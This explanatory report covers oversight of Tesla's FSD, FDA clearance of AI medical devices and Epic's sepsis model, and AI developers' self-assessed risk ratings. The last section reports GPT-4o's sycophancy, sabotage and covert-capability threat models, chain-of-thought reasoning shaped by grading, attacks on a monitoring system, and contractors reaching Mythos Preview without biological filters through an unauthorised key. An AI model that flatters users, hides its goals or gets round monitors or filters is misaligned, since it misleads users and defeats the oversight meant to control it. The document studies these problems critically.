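NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that also handles junctions and traffic lights but still requires driver supervision. In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation of 2.9 million cars after reports that FSD had driven through red lights or into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Maryland, which suggested the fault was repeatable.

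In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded another FSD investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, to an engineering analysis. The agency must complete this step before it can seek a recall, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). The investigation is examining whether FSD detects when glare or dust blinds its cameras and warns the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes in these conditions, one of them fatal. Tesla's analysis found that a later software update might have made a difference in three of them.

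Tesla told investigators that its records were too limited to consistently identify crashes that happened with FSD on, and NHTSA thinks some may have gone unreported. Unreported crashes would make FSD look safer than it is.

NHTSA's investigation now also covers Tesla's public claims. In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information, including one about whether 15 marketing statements by the company and Musk implied more automation than FSD provides, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news service 快科技.

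Some investigations have ended in Tesla's favor. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into a feature for moving a car by remote control, because incidents were rare and minor and Tesla had updated the software (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). In July, it closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 cars, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

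Early reports about individual crashes can also be wrong about the software's role. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* covers a Tesla that hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator. On 13 October 2026, another Tesla entered a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators had not yet confirmed the system was active.

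## AI medical devices cleared without clinical testing

The FDA reviews most AI medical devices before companies can sell them. These devices include software that marks possible tumours on a scan or warns of an irregular heartbeat. The FDA clears most of them because they resemble an earlier device, usually without requiring the company to test them on patients. Some hospital software needs no FDA decision. Hundreds of hospitals used one such tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it.

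### What clearance means

The FDA regulates devices according to their risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most AI devices count as moderate risk and enter the market through the 510(k) procedure. The FDA clears such a device if its intended use, technology and performance in tests show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo procedure instead. Only high-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to produce clinical evidence.

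"FDA-cleared" is a weaker claim than "FDA-approved". According to *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of heart-scan software, 97.1% of 1,016 authorised AI devices came through the 510(k) route, and clearance certifies equivalence to an earlier device, not clinical benefit. That device may itself have been cleared because it resembled an older one. If nobody tested the oldest device on patients, every later one can lack clinical evidence too.

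Companies often test these devices only on old data, such as stored scans for which doctors already know the diagnosis. These tests can measure the software's sensitivity and specificity, but not whether radiologists will follow its advice or whether patients will be better off, and the results may not hold at a hospital with different scanners. RSNA, a North American radiologists' society, told the FDA that prospective trials, which follow new patients, were still relatively scarce.

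### How many devices have published evidence

Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reviewed 521 authorised devices in 2024 and found no published clinical validation data for about 43% of them. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar proportion in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. Public documents reported a clinical study for 505 of these devices, reported no study for 218, and did not give the information for the other 180, so 44% had no reported clinical study.

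Even a reported clinical study may be hard to judge if details of its design are missing. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that only 13 of 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, and only four of those 13 had details of the study's design.

Far fewer devices have been tested in trials that measure what happens to patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the devices authorised by December 2025 to a registered trial. For 28 of the 34, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate. Only three trials mainly measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three registered trials.

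These figures probably understate the evidence, because the researchers found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages and would have missed any that the agency had not linked. They also acknowledge that a lack of published evidence does not prove that oversight was poor. Patient survival is a demanding measure for software that only moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list. Still, hospitals deciding whether to buy a device usually can't look up whether it has helped patients.

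### What recalls can show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It linked 60 devices to 182 recall events, of which 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. Seventy-nine of the 182 events (43%) occurred within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

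About 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year. The 43% figure is therefore not the share of devices that failed within a year. The recalled devices averaged three recall events each, so a small number of devices account for many of the recalls.

Many of the AI devices on the list were also cleared recently. If a device cleared in January 2024 was recalled by that November, the recall came within its first year. Having many recent devices on the list raises the share of recalls that occur in the first year, even if AI devices are no more likely to fail early than others.

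Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval, 1.6 to 4.7). Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, called the lack of clinical testing one of the most important drivers of recalls. "Unfortunately, it's not required, and so people don't do it," he told MedTech Dive.

The raw counts from Ren and colleagues show a similar pattern:

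| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Untested devices were three times as likely to be recalled as those with a reported study, but the lack of testing may not be the reason. Devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for standalone software, and a company may recall a scanner for a fault unrelated to its AI. After adjusting for this and many other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device would have a 4.9% chance of a recall in its first year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Devices with no information about a study had 1.39 times the risk of recall of those with a study, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference.

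The adjusted estimate may also understate the effect of testing. The statistical method shrinks weak effects towards zero. It also controls for problems that users and manufacturers reported after the device went on sale, and poor testing may have caused some of those problems. The true effect of testing could therefore lie anywhere between almost nothing and the threefold difference in the raw counts.

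A recall requires someone to notice the fault. Users will quickly notice if a device stops working, but a missed tumour may not be found for years, and even then people may not blame the software. Companies can also fix faults with software updates that they do not label as recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but the companies' devices may also be more widely used, which would give people more chances to find faults.

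Recall counts can't show how many clearances were premature, because a device with no recalls may work well, or nobody may have checked whether it does. To find out, researchers have to test it on new patients, as they did with Epic's sepsis predictor.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score from the data in a patient's record and can alert staff when the score is high. Epic had developed and validated the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

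The FDA had not cleared the model. US law excludes software that advises doctors from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the software must be intended to let doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations (Mondaq, *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health*, 2026). Researchers criticised the proprietary model for its opacity, so it fits this condition poorly.

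In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Wong and colleagues called this substantially worse than the performance Epic had reported.

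The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. About 70 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model would have raised alerts for 180 patients, about 23 of whom had sepsis, and missed the other 47 patients with sepsis. Choosing 180 patients at random would have found about 13.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that hospitals could set a higher alert threshold to reduce false alarms for doctors and nurses. But the model would also miss more cases at a higher threshold, and the AUC is already calculated across every possible threshold.

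Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that it had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he thought too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. In the OECD's terms, Epic's test may have been reliable without being relevant. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so an alert based on the order may come too late to be useful.

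Performance also varied widely between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, so a hospital could not have predicted its own results from any single validation.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. This version used a different type of model, which each hospital could adjust to its own past patients. Epic's internal tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites a video call with two Epic employees as the source for these figures. The study tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems.

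For each health system, the study found the score at which the model caught 60% of the included sepsis cases. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. The last column of the table counts these patients as missed.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
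|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 48% |

The new version of Epic's sepsis model clearly improves on the old one, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 when run in the background on the same patients. Its results were also fairly close to Epic's own figures. But most alerts were still false, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also differed greatly between health systems, so a threshold that works in one hospital may not work in another.

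All four health systems had already adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study can't show how it performs without that step. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt doctors to order both, which would make the model look more accurate. The researchers think this effect was limited, because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived. They did not measure whether the model saved lives.

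By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. The FDA can ask a company to recall a faulty device, but when the agency doesn't regulate the software, each hospital has to decide whether to switch.

### The case for a lighter route

The main argument for 510(k) clearance is that useful tools reach patients sooner. A trial large enough to measure deaths could take years, and the company may replace the software several times before it ends. For many moderate-risk devices, a doctor also reads the same scan and can overrule the software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access to beneficial tools and discourage investment.

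Some companies want even less review. In October 2025 the FDA received a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology software, to exempt certain products that detect disease or prioritize urgent scans. A company that already had clearance for one product could then have sold others of the same type without a new review. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai says that the goal was never to reduce safeguards and that patients are suffering because the US lags behind other countries. RSNA objected that the exemption would also cover entirely new products.

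On 1 April 2026, the FDA denied a request to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) review. It cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring devices after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency also said holding a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the methods used to develop the cleared device. The agency suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead.

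### Change plans and monitoring

The FDA's system assumes that a device stays much the same after it goes on sale, and significant changes usually require a new submission. That suits a surgical clamp better than software that its maker regularly retrains. A 2022 law therefore allowed companies to include a plan for future changes in their original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the company will develop and validate them, and their possible effects. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

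A company might plan to retrain its lung-scan software every year and release each new version only if it finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed set of scans. If the FDA approved this plan, it would be accepting the test before seeing the results. If the scans did not represent the patients doctors use the software on, every new version could pass with the same weakness.

Monitoring of AI devices in use is less developed. Companies must report adverse events, but a wrong prediction that nobody notices goes unreported. In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since required the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor these devices.

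Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirmatory data. This would resemble accelerated approval for drugs, except that the clearance would end automatically, without the FDA having to begin a withdrawal. Companies would have a strong reason to finish their studies on time.

### The US rules in 2026

By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, and 510(k) was still the usual route. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use, but it has still not finalised it. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the guidance is a priority for the fiscal year that began in October.

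In January 2026, the FDA made it easier for software that advises doctors to be exempt from review. Its revised guidance no longer considers whether a doctor would need to act quickly or whether people might rely too heavily on the software, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). A sepsis alert raises both concerns, since doctors have little time to question it. Software must still meet the four legal conditions for exemption. The day after revising this guidance, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

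Generative AI, which can produce open-ended answers, is harder to fit into this system. The FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on regulating these devices, which drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One idea is to assess them somewhat as hospitals check a doctor's credentials.

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about these devices before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Four months earlier, the agency had cited the limits of such monitoring as a reason to keep reviewing much simpler radiology software before sale.

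## AI developers' ratings of their own models, 2025–2026

Companies that build general-purpose AI models mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. They run the tests, set the pass marks and write up the results, and in the United States they do not need the kind of clearance the FDA gives to radiology software. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest, also publish ratings of how dangerous their models are. Since 2025 both have had to reverse some of their decisions.

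### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which it flattered them and endorsed plainly bad ideas, and on 28 April the company began to withdraw the update. OpenAI later wrote that the results of its standard tests had looked good and that people in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results, a decision it later called wrong.

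For sycophancy, the user trial may have been worse than no test, because people often enjoy flattery and could easily rate a sycophantic model above an honest one. OpenAI also thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. Users' taste for flattery may therefore have made the model more sycophantic in training and then helped it pass.

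OpenAI could undo the mistake quickly because the fault showed up in ordinary conversations within days. If a model helped someone with a biological weapon, the developer might not find out until after an attack.

### Treating an uncleared model as dangerous

For weapons risks, developers had begun to follow a stricter rule, treating a model as dangerous unless tests showed otherwise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), revised seven times by May 2026, ties safeguards to a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which adds filters against help with chemical and biological weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was capable enough to need these safeguards but, unlike with earlier models, could not rule it out.

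Two months later OpenAI gave a "High" rating for biology to ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI defined "High" as being able to help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, and described the rating as a precaution.

A precautionary rule makes a weak test less dangerous. Suppose a test detects only 10% of hazardous models. If developers skip safeguards on every model that passes, they release 90% of the hazardous ones unprotected. If they instead treat the test as inconclusive and add filters, the main downside is that some biologists have legitimate requests refused. The rule helps only if developers admit that the test is inconclusive and the filters work.

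### The rule-out for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached the ASL-4 threshold for AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic worries that such a model could speed up AI development so much that people could not keep control of it.

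Automated tests could no longer settle whether Opus 4.6 could do the job. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the model had roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set in advance as the limit for straightforwardly ruling this out, and it exceeded most of the thresholds on short tasks. The tests were saturated, and Anthropic had no harder ones ready that covered weeks of research work, so it relied mainly on staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could do the job with current or near-future tools.

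Some respondents thought that Opus 4.6 could already do it with sufficiently powerful scaffolding (the software around the model). Anthropic had some evidence for this, since an experimental scaffold achieved more than twice the performance of the standard one on one automated test. Barnett and Thiergart's GPT-4 Turbo example shows how much can depend on scaffolding.

Anthropic took some precautions against underestimating the model. It tested several versions from different stages of training, including some without safety training, and used the highest score. An internal team then criticised the findings before the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. These steps help if the test can still distinguish between models, but a higher score adds little once the test is saturated.

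Outside testing did not supply the missing evidence on the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. Apollo Research, an evaluator that had studied covert misbehaviour with OpenAI, had access to early versions of Opus 4.6 shortly before its release. The model often wrote that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take too long, so it gave no formal assessment. The system card says that Apollo's work should not be counted as evidence for or against the model. Many readers would probably have been reassured by a report that Apollo had found nothing alarming.

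### The sabotage report

Anthropic's policy required a detailed argument about sabotage for any model that crossed the research threshold. The company had promised to write one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed, because judging whether a model had crossed had become, in its words, "more subjective than we would like". Partly as a precaution, Anthropic did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required for Opus 4.6, although it said the model had not crossed.

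Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. The report did not cover people deliberately misusing the model.

Anthropic argued first that earlier, similar models had been widely used and that it had seen no sign of them consistently pursuing dangerous goals. Its tests of Opus 4.6 found no such goals either, and it thought the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. Even if the model sometimes behaved dangerously, Anthropic expected monitoring and the model's limited ability to carry out long plans in secret to prevent a catastrophe.

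The argument is again weakest in what it infers from a clean result. A model with dangerous goals might avoid suspicious behavior for months after its release. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility but thought that less capable models would have tried this and failed first, giving some warning. That is plausible if deception improves gradually from model to model. Anthropic also admitted that the argument could not show in advance that all its future models would be safe.

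METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but wanted further analysis in places. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had already given the same rating, calling sabotage risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025.

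Press coverage did not always preserve small differences in wording. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the risk "low, but not negligible", omitting "very" before "low". Six months later, Anthropic revised its rating by dropping the same word.

### The February ratings

Later in February, Anthropic replaced its policy with a new version, under which it reports every three to six months on the combined risk from all its models. The first of these reports, *Risk Report* (2026), rated the risk of four kinds of catastrophe, and the ratings were based on very different evidence.

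| Risk | Rating in February 2026 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | Very low but not negligible | No sign of dangerous goals, plus monitoring |
| Automated research | Very low | The model is far from able to do it |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Filters and other safeguards |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | The model is not yet able to help well-resourced groups |

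Anthropic's short argument about automated research addressed two risks: AI could accelerate a field enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or people could lose control of the AI systems doing the research. Anthropic focused on AI research, which it understood best, and treated it as an early proxy for other fields. It reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not replace the company's junior researchers, the model was unlikely to automate research anywhere else, so the risk was very low.

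The wording varied even within the document. Its summary said the model was "far from" being able to automate research, while a later passage said it was not at, "or very close to", that point. A model could fit the later description without being far from the threshold.

### What METR found

On 6 March, METR began reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's Risk Report, and on 27 April it sent Anthropic two versions of its review. METR recommends that readers use the original version, which covered the report as it stood. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, allows for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. In both versions, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim.

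Most of METR's criticism concerned the survey. The survey's key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey would have given the same result whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40% or zero.

Five of the 16 respondents initially chose an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic asked them what they had meant. Four then agreed that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the model fell short. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue. The updated version leaves out the criticism because METR expected Anthropic to correct the issue.

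Anthropic contacted only those five employees, whose answers had suggested danger, so its follow-up could correct overestimates of the model but not underestimates. Employees may also feel more pressure to play down a risk in conversation than in a survey. METR considered this a minor problem and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

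The form may have nudged people towards the same answer. Respondents read at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling ASL-4 in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also considered 16 responses a small sample. Even if the 16 respondents had been chosen at random and all had answered no, up to 17% of all staff could have answered yes, at the 95% confidence level.

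A larger survey might not have helped. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. The trial shows that people can be badly wrong about how AI affects their own work, though it gives no reason to think that Anthropic's staff had underestimated AI, since the programmers had overestimated it. METR especially doubted that employees who had not used a model for long could judge the most it might achieve.

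METR also objected to the argument Anthropic based on the survey. It said research could speed up enormously without being fully automated, if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. METR therefore considered a junior researcher's job the wrong threshold if the danger comes from speed. It thought AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields, but said Anthropic had not made the case for this.

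### A conclusion that was probably right

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, though it would likely have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. By late April it had also run its own tests of the model, and months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR accepted four of the five claims it picked out from the report. It was uncertain about the other, that a model's inability to fully automate research is enough to make the risk low.

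The lack of public reports is better evidence here than the lack of human BSE cases was in 1990, because so many people are trying to use the model to do a researcher's job that the ability would probably show within months. The evidence is still limited, because the people most likely to automate AI research work at AI companies, which don't always publish what they find. It also came from releasing the model, so nobody could have had it in February.

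METR's conclusion also came late. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, almost three weeks before METR finished. Claude Mythos Preview was a more capable model, and METR's conclusion did not apply to it. Three days later, Anthropic corrected the update to say, among other things, that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

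METR's independence was limited too. Anthropic supplied much of the evidence privately and could have vetoed publication of the review, but it did not do so and removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information. Two days after METR delivered its review, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

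### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. It raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, a category that replaced sabotage, from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a "very low" rating but raised it because it was less certain of them.

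Those arguments were more formal than in February. Anthropic divided misalignment into kinds it knew about and kinds it might have missed. For each kind, it considered how likely the problem was, how much harm it would do and how much of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. Multiplying these quantities gives the expected harm, but nobody has measured most of them.

Much of the case depends on the claim that Anthropic's models do not have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the tests and monitoring used to check them. If they had such capabilities, the absence of observed misbehaviour would be much weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic accepted that if this claim failed, many of its others would fail too. The evidence for the claim comes largely from tests, which a model with these capabilities might be able to undermine. DeepMind's case that its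 model could not scheme had a similar problem.

The report also gave reasons to doubt one of the main tools for finding hidden motives, which is reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. If training rewards a model partly for how this reasoning looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, regardless of what it then does. Anthropic found that it had accidentally exposed this reasoning to grading in 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Several times, it had believed that it had fixed nearly all such errors and then found more.

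In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, the blogger thezvi welcomed these disclosures but found the arguments weaker than he had expected. He was inclined to call the risk "medium". He also noted that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions, so the choice between them depends partly on impressions. Without definitions, outsiders cannot tell whether the change in August meant a risk twice as large or a hundred times as large.

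Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 check the draft against internal messages, documents and code, which took 24 minutes. Its review described the draft as largely faithful but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", and it objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic called these criticisms fair and published them without fully addressing them first. The model had access to records that few outsiders see, but it was also one of the models whose alignment was in question, so its approval is weak evidence of the draft's accuracy.

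According to the same text, senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the rating. Anthropic chose the more cautious option before anyone had shown that its previous conclusion was wrong. By contrast, ministers in the BSE crisis strengthened their assurances when a cat died of a similar disease in 1990.

### The safeguards that were switched off

However, Anthropic changed its rating for known chemical and biological weapons because the February rating was already wrong when Anthropic published it.

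Anthropic had relied on classifiers since May 2025, when it released Opus 4 under ASL-3. These separate AI systems block answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but they did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious activity. The gap lasted until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admitted that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated people it was worried about.

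According to the February report, Anthropic tested the classifiers by paying outsiders to find ways around them and having its own teams attack them. Those tests can show how well a classifier resists attackers when it is running, but not whether it is running everywhere it should be. Nobody checked whether the classifiers were running on the contractor platforms, because Anthropic had not considered those platforms a source of risk.

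After finding the gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything people had written on the platforms during the period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors were supposed to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

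This is fairly reassuring, because an attacker would probably have needed long conversations and most of these were short. But the test's sensitivity is unknown, because reading flagged transcripts cannot reveal what Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Misuse would also have been easy to hide in the exercises, because a request for help with a weapon would have looked like part of the job, and Anthropic thought that someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired for one. By the rule of three, finding no misuse in 30 of the 378 is compatible with misuse in up to about a tenth of them.

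Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real danger, but that it made other undiscovered gaps more likely. It now rates the risk in February as "low", up from "very low but not negligible" in the original report. A separate failure supports the more cautious rating. In April, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained an unauthorised key to its models, which gave them access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the access within a day of learning of it.

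As a precaution, Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous, but it then took for granted that the safeguards covered everyone using its models.

### Changing tests and thresholds

Anthropic was also less confident about automated research in its August report. thezvi reports that the company now calls this risk "low"; in February it had used "very low" in the table, but "low" in the text beneath. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes Anthropic explaining that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". By then, its unreleased Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest released model.

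Anthropic had begun to supplement its staff's opinions with a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the cause of past technical problems at the company that people have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model capable of replacing its research staff would score about 85%. Unlike the survey, the test can show how far each model is from that threshold. But no model has reached 85%, so nobody can yet check whether a model with that score could do the work. The test also leaves out much of what researchers do, such as deciding what to study.

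The definition of the threshold also changed in April, when Anthropic clarified that AI would have to double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. The company says Claude has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Checking this requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI. The 2026 survey did not try to make that estimate, which gets harder as AI writes most of the company's code.

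Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the groups the company worried about. Since May 2026, the AI must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may already give such groups significant help but do not meet the new definition. A model may therefore have stayed below the threshold because Anthropic changed the definition.

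Anthropic says the new definition fits the threat better. That could be true, since help that saves an expert time is less dangerous than help that replaces the expert. thezvi accepts that developers must sometimes relax a rule, but argues that they should need much stronger reasons when a model is about to break it. A threshold fixed in advance is useful mainly because a company can't adjust it after seeing the result.

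The estimates of the danger itself are also very uncertain. Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to develop a novel weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, or release it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. If there are ten such groups, a number that fits the totals thezvi quotes, the overall chance per decade is between one in 20,000 and one in 50, a 400-fold range. A catastrophe on the scale Anthropic has in mind would be worse than COVID-19.

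Anthropic's trust had not asked for an outside review of the August report. If the company keeps to its schedule, the next report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027.

### OpenAI slows the release of Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its upcoming model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios.

Like Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4, this decision did not require proof that the model was dangerous. But a delay can hurt a developer more than adding filters, especially if competitors carry on, and Anthropic was not broadly slowing its own development.

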